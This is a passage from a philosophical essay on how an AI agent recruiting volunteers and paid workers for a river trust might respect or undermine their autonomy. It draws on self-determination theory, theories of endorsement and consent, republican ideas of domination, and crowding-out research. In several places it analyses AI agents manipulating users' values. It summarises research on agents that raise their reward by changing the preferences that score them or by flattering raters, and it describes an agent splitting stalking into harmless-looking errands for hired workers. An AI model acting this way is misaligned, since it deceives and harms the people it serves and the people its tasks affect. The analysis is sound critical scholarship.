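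The workplace evidence is more mixed. Slemp and colleagues found almost the same correlation between a manager's support and how well workers' need for autonomy was met in individualist countries (0.57) and collectivist ones (0.54), though they had only six samples from the latter. With more studies and a different statistical model, Hagger and McAnally Star found that need support was more strongly linked overall to good outcomes in individualist countries. So the need may well be universal but vary in practical importance.

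Ryan and Deci also accept that behaviour American students would find controlling may bother students elsewhere much less. An agent therefore can't tell from a message's wording alone whether the message will control someone. The agent has to learn how that person takes such messages, and this knowledge could also help it make her feel free when she isn't.

### Feeling free while serving someone else

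If autonomy is a feeling, a system might produce that feeling for its own purposes. Ryan and Deci themselves say that successful video games attract players by satisfying the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. A company can design a game to satisfy those needs because doing so keeps people playing, even if they have something better to do.

Work can be designed in the same way. In *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization*, Valovy (2025) assigned programmers to roles that suited their personalities and reports that intrinsic motivation rose by an average of 23% among professionals. Most people would be glad of work that suits them, but an employer could use the same method to get people to work longer hours than they otherwise would.

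The river agent might find that "it's entirely up to you" brings in more volunteers than "please come". It could then send that phrase to everyone, with a sympathetic line about the mud. Dana would feel respected and would report on every questionnaire that her needs had been met. Meanwhile, the trust could be planning to dismiss its paid coordinator once it had enough volunteers.

One reply is that people can often sense pressure behind an apparently free choice. This ability helps against clumsy systems, but much less against a system that has learned from thousands of responses which phrases don't feel like pressure.

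A better reply draws on integrated regulation, the idea that a motive is fully a person's own only if it fits with the rest of what they value. Gagné and colleagues describe a "dark side" of internalization, in which workers may make an organization's harmful goals their own and find their work meaningful even though it conflicts with their deeper values. The theorists call these motives *compartmentalized*, and say that people tend to hold them defensively and experience them as less authentic. So the theory gives grounds for criticising an employer even when its staff feel perfectly committed.

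Researchers measure integrated regulation less than any other part of the continuum. The common form of the index leaves it out. Slemp and colleagues found fewer than three studies that related it to managers' support, and Gagné and colleagues say that it is hard to distinguish from neighbouring motives with questionnaires. Checking for it might not help in Dana's case anyway, because her wish to look after the river could fit her values perfectly and the trust could still be exploiting it.

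Designers could check for this more directly. Janssen and Schadenberg's guidelines for social robots, which Glawe and colleagues summarise, recommend preventing excessive engagement and assessing whether users still act in line with their own values. But the studies Glawe and colleagues reviewed mostly looked at the robot's interface and the immediate task, and paid little attention to users' wider lives.

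### What the theory makes of the five tactics

**The request** does well by this standard because the agent gives Dana a reason, admits that the work is muddy and leaves the decision to her. The agent could spoil it by telling her that she *should* come, or improve it by asking what put her off after the spring. The agent may have chosen these words only to raise attendance. That possibility troubled Klenk, but it matters less here as long as Dana doesn't experience the words as pressure.

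The wage is an external motive, but paying people is compatible with the theory. A fair hourly rate with no conditions is less likely to feel controlling than a bonus that Dana loses if she misses a week. Gagné and colleagues cite evidence that fair pay reduces the sense of being controlled and increases intrinsic motivation. But if Dana comes only for the money, the agent has given her no reason to come once the budget runs out.

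The leaderboard mixes information with control. A count of bags could show Dana that her work makes a difference, especially if it showed her stretch getting cleaner since the spring. The ranking has the same fault as a school grade, since it mainly shows who did better. The streak is worse, because it pressures her every week without giving her any information about the river. The trust could keep the count and drop the ranking and the streak.

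**The guilt message** fails because it is designed to produce an introjected motive. If it works, Dana goes to the river to stop feeling bad. It fails even if the agent tells Dana why it chose guilt, and even if she does owe Ruth some help. The theory differs most from the hidden-influence and trickery accounts on this point.

The evidence that such motives do harm is suggestive but not solid. When Hagger and McAnally Star accounted for workers' other motives, introjected motives were associated with higher turnover and lower well-being. But the simple correlation with turnover was close to zero, and workers with more introjected motives reported slightly less burnout. The agent could avoid the problem by telling Dana that Ruth would be glad of some help and that it's fine to say no.

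**The handover** comes closest to what the theorists recommend. Learning to plan the rota builds Dana's competence, working with the others gives her company, and running the group lets her make the decisions. The agent still has to provide enough structure, and it would be abandoning her if it withdrew before she could brief a newcomer or deal with a cancelled Saturday.

The theory has more difficulty with a handover that secretly prepares Dana to replace the paid coordinator. She might enjoy the work, believe in it and score 13 on the index, as Ruth does. Her answers to the questionnaire would reveal the problem only if she found out about the plan and then felt that the trust had used her.

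## The view that a change of values is legitimate if the person can endorse it

Some philosophers hold that an agent may change what a person wants, even deeply, as long as the person can endorse both the new motive and the way it came about. If the agent is secretly preparing Dana to replace the paid coordinator, they would ask whether she could still accept her new commitment to the river once she knew what the agent had done to produce it.

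Most of us have accepted changes to our values from teachers and friends. The difficulty is that a person who looks back and approves of a change already has the new values.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving did not decide what they do. Frankfurt calls a wish about which desire should lead to action a second-order volition. On his account, the unwilling addict's will is not free, because the craving decides what they do despite this wish. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

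If the guilt message works, Dana may go to the river while wishing she didn't give in to guilt so easily. Another volunteer might be glad that guilt gets her out of bed, and on Frankfurt's account she acts on a motive of her own. Both motives would count as controlled in self-determination theory.

It is hard to say what endorsing a desire involves. If it only means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can endorse a craving. It could instead mean approving of the desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that people have many authentic traits they don't fully approve of. Dana may be competitive and a little ashamed of it, but the trait is still hers. Critics also object that too much emphasis on rational self-examination portrays the autonomous person as a cold calculator, when many commitments grow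 out of care for other people.

### The history of a desire

Dana's approval of a motive could itself be the product of manipulation. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination can produce them too. We could ask whether Dana approves of her own approval, but then we would have to check that judgment as well, and so on without end.

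John Christman responds by considering how the desire developed. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, calls this historical component a crucial advance. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's first condition: the person did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The hypothetical case matters because nobody notices all their desires developing. The person's reflection on that development must also be free of distorting influences.

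Suppose Dana comes to care about the river after weeks of messages. We then tell her that the agent tried flattery first, switched to nest counts and kept sending them because she replied. Her desire passes Christman's first condition if she would have let this continue had she known at the time. It fails if she would have blocked the number, even if she still cares about the river today.

People can endorse a change in their values only if they can find out that it is happening. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) makes this a basic condition of authentic change and describes an experiment in which it may not have been met. People wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant biased for or against it. The bias showed up in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants noticed the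 bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. The researchers measured opinions about social media rather than people's deepest values, and did so soon after the writing task. Still, people who miss a slant in a text they are writing themselves may well miss a slower change in their values.

Buijsman and colleagues also think that changed values are harder to repair than lost skills. Sometimes people can recover a skill just by working without the AI system. Someone whose values have changed may resist changing them back, and may no longer be able to tell which ones were authentic.

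### Reasons a learner only partly grasps

Asking people to approve a change in advance would avoid some of these problems, but people often can't judge a value before they hold it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences *transformative* because they change people, including their values, in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives the example of becoming a parent. Someone who loves quiet weekends may have good reason not to want a child, but once they are a parent, they may be unable to imagine life without one. It isn't obvious that either set of values should determine whether the choice was good.

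Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* explains how such a change can still be rational. Someone might want to appreciate haute cuisine before they can taste what is good about it. They act on what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good", and learn to see the rest as they go. She calls their reasons for acting *proleptic*, meaning that those reasons rest on a value the learner can't yet fully see.

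Dana's question about birds may have been the beginning of something like aspiration. The agent could help her pursue it by telling her where the nests are and when to look. But it could also misuse the idea of aspiration to excuse almost any pressure, by predicting that she will see the point later. Callard's learners guide themselves to their new values, so an agent that chooses new values for Dana and hides them from her can't claim to be helping her aspire.

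Some apparent changes of value are really changes of belief. In one of Ammann's examples, someone who likes chocolate loses interest in a yellow box after learning it is empty. If Dana already loves birds and the agent tells her that litter endangers the nests, it has given her a fact she can check. Making her love birds would need more justification.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here concerns how the change happened. Judging the new values themselves is harder, because the change alters the standard the person uses to judge them.

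Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts. He can stop whenever he likes. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley never goes looking for jazz, but a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about it until Finley is obsessed.

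Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between, mainly because they differed in how far they directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Finley could have closed the app, but commercial incentives helped determine what it showed, and such apps can encourage compulsive use.

Ammann offers this only as a starting point, and it can't be the whole answer. A new parent can't back out halfway, but few people would call a parent's new values illegitimate. Perhaps a free decision at the beginning can make up for the lack of an exit later. If so, an agent should be most careful about asking for a first commitment when later ones will be hard to undo.

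The duty not to *prevent* change is easier to overlook. An AI assistant that suggests hobbies based only on what someone already likes may keep them from discovering anything new to care about. An agent that treats Dana's current values as fixed could do the same to her.

### When an agent can change the values that score it

Developers face these questions when they decide what to reward an agent for. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises a model by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman in which a software agent's reward depends on what its user does, such as clicking on a video. The model divides interactions into trading, nudging, coercion and deception. If the agent is rewarded only for clicks, a deception earns it as much reward as an honest trade that works equally well.

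The agent also learns from how the user responds, and its next choice influences the user again. The researchers warn that this feedback loop can reinforce people's weaknesses and, as in addiction, widen the gap between their actions and their goals. In some experiments since then, language models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate users.

Rewarding the agent for satisfying people's values, and not just for getting their clicks, doesn't solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change the values by which they are scored. In its model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they rate an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside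 world, so the same action can get different scores depending on which θ we use.

Suppose the trust wants help on a Friday evening, which Dana would normally spend with her family. She values the family evening at 6 and the clean-up at 4. The agent talks her into coming anyway and keeps persuading her while she works. By the time she gets home, she values a clean-up at 9 and still values the family evening at 6. The influence succeeded by her later values, since she gained 3 (9 − 6), but by her earlier values she lost 2 (4 − 6 = −2).

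Suppose she goes four Fridays in a row. If the agent had left her alone, she would have had four family evenings worth 6 × 4 = 24. The table shows how much better or worse persuasion is than leaving her alone under three ways of scoring.

| Whose values count | One Friday | Four Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: the values Dana started with | 4 − 6 = −2 | (4 × 4) − 24 = −8 |
| Current: the values she has as each evening begins | 4 − 6 = −2 | (4 + 9 + 9 + 9) − 24 = 7 |
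| Final: the values she ends up with | 9 − 6 = 3 | (9 × 4) − 24 = 12 |

An agent scored by *initial* values would leave Dana with her family. Scoring this way can lock people into the values they had when it began, even though it seems safe. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Scored this way, the chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

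Scoring an agent by a person's initial values doesn't always stop it from changing that person either. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An agent scored by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there however miserable he was.

With *current* values, the agent has no reason to persuade Dana if it plans for only one Friday. Over two Fridays, persuasion scores 4 + 9 = 13, while two family evenings score only 12. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first. They prove that if life after the change scores higher on average, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

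Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time are scored in nearly this way. Making them plan less far ahead removes some of the incentives but can create others, such as an incentive to use clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and reduces users' trust only later.

Scoring by *final* values is the most permissive option. Persuading Dana is already worthwhile for the agent on the first Friday, and her earlier objections don't affect the score. The agent would score even higher by making her value clean-ups at 10, whether it used nest counts or guilt to do so. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model may learn to win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

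Carroll and colleagues argue that the numbers alone may not be enough to tell good influence from bad, even with a better formula. They compare two cases. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if he came to believe them. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges.

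Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical. Each step is scored by the values the person holds at the time, so the first push scores −100 and each later push scores 100. Leaving the unchanged person alone scores 10 each time. Over three steps, pushing totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing totals 30, so the agent pushes both of them. Most people would want to protect Bob, and many would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat them the same way.

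Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. Their most careful proposal lets the agent act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of values the person could come to have. This protects Dana's Fridays, because losing them is worse than doing nothing by her earlier values. But it leaves Diana on the couch, and in many settings it would forbid the agent to do anything.

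Their model lets Dana rate her evenings, but she can't directly rate the change in herself. They suggest that future models could let people evaluate the move from one set of values to another, which is close to what Frankfurt and Christman ask for. That evaluation might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since Bob might reject the way the videos drew him in, while Diana might have signed up for a trainer because she knew she would resist.

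### Manipulation that produces its own approval

The most serious objection to the endorsement view is that if manipulation is thorough enough, the victim will endorse both the new values and the process that produced them. Bob may approve of the way the videos drew him in, and Elsa may say that the cult's methods were harsh and that she is grateful for them.

Milder influence can also cause some of a person's later approval of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak beforehand. So Dana might come to approve of her Fridays at the river partly because she had already given up evenings with her family to be there.

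The best reply is that approval counts only if the process left the person able to question the change and refuse it. We can ask whether Elsa could leave the cult, hear criticism of it and see her old friends, and whether the drugs left her able to think clearly. If not, her gratitude doesn't make the change legitimate. These questions avoid the endless series of approvals because they don't depend on how she feels about her feelings. Kanwal and Tran similarly list reflective endorsement and protection against manipulation as separate requirements.

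The reply handles cults well but gradual influence less well. Finley was always free to close the app. Dana could refuse any one of a hundred messages and still end up with values she would never have agreed to adopt. She might still be able to question what was happening but never have an occasion to do so.

Childhood is a problem too, because none of us could refuse our upbringing. A strict version of the reply would therefore make everyone's values illegitimate. A more sensible test is whether people can examine and revise those values as adults. But we would have to decide how much of this ability is enough and which influences damage it, which revives many of the disagreements about manipulation. The endorsement view can't replace a theory of manipulation, but it does add a reason to track people's values over time rather than only judging individual messages.

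The trust could make Dana's approval more informative by explaining how the agent chose its messages, pausing them for a month and introducing her to someone who had left the group. If she still wanted to come, we would learn much more from that than from a cheerful answer the day after a message.

### Which tactics Dana could accept

The request is easy to accept because it mostly gives Dana facts about the litter and the mud. If those facts make her care more about the river, she can look back at the message and see what changed her mind. The wage needn't change her values. She can take the money, find the work dull and still be comfortable with her motive. If being paid gradually made her see the river as only a job, that change would be legitimate only if she could accept it too.

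The leaderboard could lead Dana to care about her streak for its own sake. Some people would welcome this because they know they keep up a habit only when they are counting, while others would be embarrassed to find that they had left a family lunch to protect a streak. Under the endorsement view, the decision is Dana's, so the agent should ask her before it starts counting and let her turn the streak off without losing her place in the group.

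This view is more lenient about guilt than self-determination theory is. Dana might decide that she had let Ruth down and be glad that someone reminded her. But she would also have to accept that the agent searched her old apologies for a weakness, and most people would probably have resisted that if they had known. If Dana would have too, the guilt message fails on Christman's account, even if she is now a devoted volunteer.

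The handover may change Dana more than any other tactic, but it can still be the most legitimate. It begins with an interest of her own, she can stop after any lesson, and the agent withdraws at the end. But she can't accept something nobody has told her about. If the trust plans to dismiss its coordinator once Dana is ready, it has to tell her while she can still refuse. If she would have refused to put the coordinator out of a job, her new motive fails the test, however much she loves the work.

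## Consent to open offers, and the power of the one who makes them

People deciding whether to take a job usually look at the work, the hours and the pay. Few worry about whether they could endorse the way they came to want their wages. Some philosophers think the river agent may deal with Dana on the same terms. In their view, it respects her autonomy if it tells her honestly what it wants and what it will pay, and she is free to say no. Her reasons for accepting are her own business, and so is what the work does to her motives.

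Critics object that this consent view considers only one offer at a time. An agent that assigns the work, sets the pay and rates the workers can be honest in every message and still leave people afraid to refuse its offers.

### Why offers don't coerce

Much of the debate about payment and consent comes from medical research, where recruiters pay people to do unpleasant and sometimes risky things. Wertheimer (2014), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, argues that threats reduce a person's options while offers add to them, so payment never coerces anyone. In one example, a cholera vaccine trial paid volunteers $3,000 to receive a vaccine or a placebo, later drink a solution containing the cholera pathogen, and spend 12 days in hospital.

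In Wertheimer's view, the trial did not coerce people, even those who badly needed the money. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy because the alternative is death still gives valid consent. We also don't usually call it coercion when someone takes an unpleasant job to support a family.

Many people who oversee research disagree. In a survey by Wertheimer and colleagues, 82% of respondents agreed that payment is coercive if participants feel it leaves them no reasonable alternative, and 65% agreed that it is coercive if it gets someone to take part who otherwise wouldn't. By the second standard, almost every wage is coercive, including $20 paid to a teenager for mowing a neighbor's lawn.

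Protecting people from offers can also leave them worse off. A review board that cuts a payment from $3,000 to $300 takes money from people who had decided the trial was worth it. *Payment in challenge studies* warns that exaggerated fears of coercion lead to unfair underpayment.

Wertheimer accepts that consent can fail in other ways. A payment is an *undue inducement* if it distorts someone's judgment, for example by making them think only about the money and ignore the risks. Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation also makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So a defender of the consent view can still object to the guilt message, but only with some account of manipulation.

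Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline used to judge it. In his 1987 book on coercion, Wertheimer sets that baseline at what the person is entitled to. Under his two-part test, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

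Suppose Joel has worked ten paid Saturdays for the trust, and the agent writes to him that he will lose his place unless he also works on Sunday. If the trust has promised him work all season, this is a threat. If it has promised him nothing, the agent is only offering him two days' work instead of one. The test therefore gives the least protection to workers with the fewest rights.

### Offers that a person can't afford to refuse

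Some philosophers think offers can coerce. David Zimmerman imagines someone destitute on an island whose only prospect is to work for a pittance. If the employer also stops anyone from building a boat to leave, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because the person would do better without the employer's interference. One could reply that the employer coerces the person by preventing the boats, not by offering the job. Joan McGregor thinks a stronger party coerces a weaker one when it takes advantage of the weaker party's need for its help to avoid some serious evil, no matter who caused the hardship.

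Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, try to settle the dispute by separating two kinds of coercion. They agree with Wertheimer that a genuine offer leaves consent valid. But they argue that an offer can still subject a person to someone else's will, which is bad for that person even if they consent. This happens when three conditions hold:

1. The person acts because it is their only way to avoid something they find unacceptably bad.
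2. Someone else got them to act by helping to make this their only way out.
3. The two of them are not acting for the same reasons.

Suppose researchers offer $100 to join a drug trial in a place where most people live on less than a dollar a day. Someone who enrols only to feed their children, with no interest in the research, probably meets all three conditions. An American student who could earn $5,000 in a flu study usually doesn't meet them, because the alternative, taking on more debt, is unwelcome but bearable. Dying patients may have no alternative to an experimental treatment, but if they join mainly to help find a cure for others, they share the researchers' purpose.

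Paying people less doesn't make them freer, because the worse someone's alternatives are, the more they are subject to another person's will, and a smaller payment doesn't improve those alternatives. Millum and Garnett therefore suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or share the project's goals, or else paying enough to make up for the loss of freedom.

London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, thinks they concede too much to Wertheimer. If subjection is a kind of unfreedom, consent given under it should count as tainted. London would keep research payments low, so that people take part because they value the research or its medical benefits. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* also favours small payments, on the grounds that a large one can be irresistible to people who don't want to take part.

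Low pay may keep reluctant people out of a medical trial, but it is a poor way to protect workers, because those with other options would turn the job down and the rest would do the same work for less. Millum and Garnett have the better argument, though London is right to ask why a loss of freedom should not affect consent.

### Ruth Grant's tests for incentives

The political theorist Ruth Grant accepts many incentives but doesn't think voluntary agreement is enough to justify them. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she points out that mice in a maze can also choose between left and right. Her book *Strings Attached* (2011) treats incentives as a form of power because they can get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

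A review from the Cato Institute lists Grant's three conditions for using power ethically: the purpose must be legitimate, the response must be voluntary, and the effect on character must be acceptable. Grant applies them to persuasion and coercion as well. A homeowner may drive out an intruder at gunpoint. A young man who charms a rich widow out of her money does wrong, even though he uses no force.

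Plea bargaining shows why purpose matters. A defendant may freely accept a shorter sentence in return for pleading guilty, but Grant argues that bargaining can't serve the purposes of criminal justice, which are truth and justice. She urges prosecutors not to offer tempting deals when the evidence of guilt is weak.

Cleaning a river is a legitimate purpose, and Dana can refuse the wage, so the paid clean-up meets Grant's first two conditions. The effect on character is harder to judge. Grant says incentives often insult people when they replace persuasion or go against a generous impulse, because they imply the person wouldn't act otherwise. Dana might feel insulted if the agent offered her money for something she had been glad to do for free.

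Defenders of the consent view can object that if Dana wants to be paid for her Saturdays, a river trust should not try to protect her from becoming more mercenary. This is a fair objection to refusing her the money, but a weaker reason to ignore the effects altogether. An agent that pays hundreds of residents may change how a whole town thinks about volunteering, and no single resident can consent to that.

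### The boss who could interfere but doesn't

Republican philosophers, named for the ancient Roman republic, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, however much the master allows. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that one agent *dominates* another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, and deceiving or manipulating the person about it.

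Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. The workers suffer no interference, but they speak only with the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit says American colonists made the same complaint in the 1760s. The British Parliament had repealed an unpopular stamp tax but declared its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

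Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and entering contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They don't need protection from every trivial penalty, and social norms can sometimes provide enough. But an employer's goodwill is not enough, so workers also need employment law and the ability to organise. They may need welfare payments too, so that no one can use their poverty to get them to sign a bad contract.

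The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this makes domination inescapable, since some group could always band together against you. Pettit replies that a group that might form differs from one that already has power. The other volunteers could gang up to drive Dana off the riverbank, but that possibility alone doesn't give them power over her, whereas an agent that controls Joel's shifts already has power over him.

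Whether an AI agent can dominate anyone is less clear. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes Sparks and Jayaram's argument that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. But Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of the world. Many AI agents seem to fit this description. Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, which is harder to establish for software.

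The trust's managers have power over Joel whether or not the agent has a will of its own, because they can change its instructions or switch it off. Kolodny's own theory concerns inferiority to another person, so under that theory, too, Joel's complaint would be against the managers.

### Employers as private governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar complaint about ordinary employers in *Private Government* (2017). In a preface to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she says that US law makes employers dictators of their workplaces, with power even over workers' lives off duty. Maden (2026) quotes her as saying that bosses "don't merely govern workers; they dominate them". She calls this government private because it is largely unaccountable to the people under it.

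Defenders of the consent view can point out that workers agreed to the job and can quit, which a dictator's subjects usually can't. But a worker can agree to the wage without having any say over the orders that follow. According to an LSE review of the book, Anderson thinks the picture of free markets and equal contracts hides the hierarchy that workers enter once they accept a job.

Even critics of employers disagree about how much the freedom to quit helps. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that employers would still dominate workers even if companies competed hard for staff and everyone had an unconditional income, because market pressure forces employers to use their power against workers' interests. Domination might remain, but a worker who could live without the job would have much less to fear from losing it. Changing jobs helps less if every employer uses the same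 software with the same rules.

### Games that win effort

The sociologist Michael Burawoy operated machines in a Chicago factory for ten months to find out why manual workers put in so much effort. He concluded in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that they had turned the work into a game. The factory paid by the piece, and operators earned extra for exceeding the quota.

*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) quotes Burawoy's description of how each operator chose a target. Some were satisfied with 125%, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%, the ceiling everyone recognised. They called hitting the target "making out".

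In a passage that Cosmonaut's *Putting Labor Process in Play* (2025) reproduces, Burawoy writes that once he had a chance of making out, the game's uncertainty absorbed him and he found himself "spontaneously cooperating with management". His standing on the shop floor also depended on the game, since few operators would talk to him until he could make out with ease.

Burawoy uses "consent" to mean the willing cooperation that taking part produces, whereas Wertheimer means permission that a person gives beforehand. Cooperation of Burawoy's kind can grow without anyone agreeing to the rules. An operator busy reaching 125% of the quota isn't asking who set it or who keeps the profit. *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (Burawoy, 2012) still describes discipline at work as a product of both coercion and consent.

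Uncertainty doesn't explain all such effort. Casas Gonzalez (2025) studied a German electronics manufacturer where workers felt too unsure of the outcome for Burawoy's explanation to fit. They still tried very hard to meet unrealistic targets, and even organised informally to do so.

The river agent's leaderboard could work like the factory game. Dana might spend her mornings trying to beat Tom's bag count and never ask why the trust counts bags. A factory quota applied to everyone on the same job, but an agent could adjust each person's target every week to keep it just within reach. Researchers have since studied similar games on gig platforms.

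A defender of the consent view would say there is nothing wrong with making dull work fun. That seems right if Dana knows how the agent sets her target and can stop playing without losing anything. It is less convincing when her pay depends on the score, because then she loses pay if she stops playing.

### Knowing who is asking, and answering back

On RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small tasks, workers may know little about who they are working for. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it is unclear who has made the contract and whom a worker could sue for unpaid wages. It also describes how an agent could split the stalking of one person into errands that look harmless. One worker might note when someone leaves a building, another might photograph an address, and a third might check which car is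 parked outside.

Each worker in the stalking example receives an accurate description of the task and can decline it, so the consent view needs to require more than accurate instructions. A sensible rule would require whoever makes the offer to disclose any purpose that might lead a reasonable person to refuse. A shelf-stacker doesn't need to see the shop's business plan, but these workers should know what their errands are for.

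Republicans have another reason to want disclosure, because people can't challenge a power if they don't know who holds it. But disclosure alone wouldn't satisfy them. Joel might know who owns the agent and exactly how it rates him, and still have no way to correct a false rating. The lawyer in Iran who wrote the JURIST article signed up for RentAHuman and learned that its bounties weren't available there. The platform disclosed the restriction but cited no law that the lawyer could have disputed.

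The agent also knows far more about Joel than he knows about it. The agent may know from its records that he replies within a minute at the end of the month, when his rent is due, and it could use that knowledge to offer him less than it offers Dana. Wertheimer could call the lower offer exploitative, since the agent would be using Joel's need to gain an unfair share of the benefit, but he would not call it coercive. Republicans would object to the agent's freedom to set a private rate for each person, even if the agent never used that freedom. Publishing one rate for everyone would address both objections.

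### The same wage for Dana and Joel

Suppose the agent offers $20 an hour and describes the work honestly. Dana has a salary and would spend the money on a weekend away. Wertheimer would find nothing wrong with the offer. Nor would Millum and Garnett, because Dana can refuse without facing an outcome she finds unacceptable. The agent could stop inviting her or give her a poor rating, but neither would give her much reason to fear it, so she can tell the trust that its gloves are useless and leave.

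Joel has lost his job. The trust now runs paid clean-ups five days a week, and he relies on them for his rent. He gets the same message and the same $20 an hour. Wertheimer would still count his consent as valid, and add that protecting him by withdrawing the offer would leave him with one fewer option. This is a strong point, and anyone who wants to forbid the offer has to explain how Joel will pay his rent without it.

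But Joel can't risk a poor rating. He may come in with a fever, put up with the useless gloves and avoid posting about the sewage upstream. He may do this even if the agent has never dropped anyone. Similarly, a worker at Andon Market, the shop that an AI agent manages, stayed because they needed the job. Pettit would say that the agent or the trust's managers dominate Joel. Millum and Garnett would say that the offer subjects him to the trust's will, though less so if he also cares about the river.

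The trust could keep the offer and reduce its power over Joel. It could guarantee his hours for the season, publish the rules for ratings and let him take a complaint to someone who can overrule the agent. The guarantee would also matter on Wertheimer's view, because if the agent then told Joel to work on Sunday or lose his place, it would be threatening to take away something the trust owed him. The trust would have to make the guarantee in its own name, since Joel can't sue the agent for breaking it.

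## Do pay, fines and monitoring weaken people's own motives?

A wage that Joel needs may put off Dana, who came to the river twice in the spring without pay. Psychologists and economists call it *crowding out* when a reward, a penalty or control weakens a person's own motive for doing something. If this happens often, the trust could spend its budget on wages and end up with fewer people who care about the river.

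Crowding out can take two forms. Sometimes fewer people do a task when money is on offer than would do it unpaid. In other cases pay works while it lasts, but afterwards people are less willing to do the task than they were before anyone paid them. Economists have mostly looked for the first effect and psychologists for the second, so the two fields' results often don't contradict each other.

### Puzzles and felt-tip pens

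Edward Deci started the debate with an experiment published in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Behaviourists at the time expected people who stopped being paid for an activity to gradually return to doing it as much as they had before the pay began. Deci predicted that they would do it less, because they would have come to see the money as their reason for doing it.

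*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how Deci tested this. Twenty-four students came to three sessions on different days and fitted three-dimensional shapes together to match pictures. Halfway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told this group the money had run out.

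The students who had earned money lost more interest in the puzzles between the first and third sessions than the others did, but the difference was only marginally significant. Deci also studied two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper, and paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. The unpaid team kept getting faster, but the paid team hardly improved once the pay stopped. With only two teams, almost any other difference between them could explain this result. In a third experiment, Deci praised students for their puzzles instead of paying them, and they kept their interest while the control group's declined.

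Ryan and colleagues admit that these results are weak, even though self-determination theory grew out of this work. They think no leading journal would publish the 1971 paper today. An obvious rival explanation is that students who expected another dollar were annoyed when they didn't get it.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett avoided this problem in a 1973 study of 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing and then gave it to them. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who got it as a surprise and 17% for those who got nothing.

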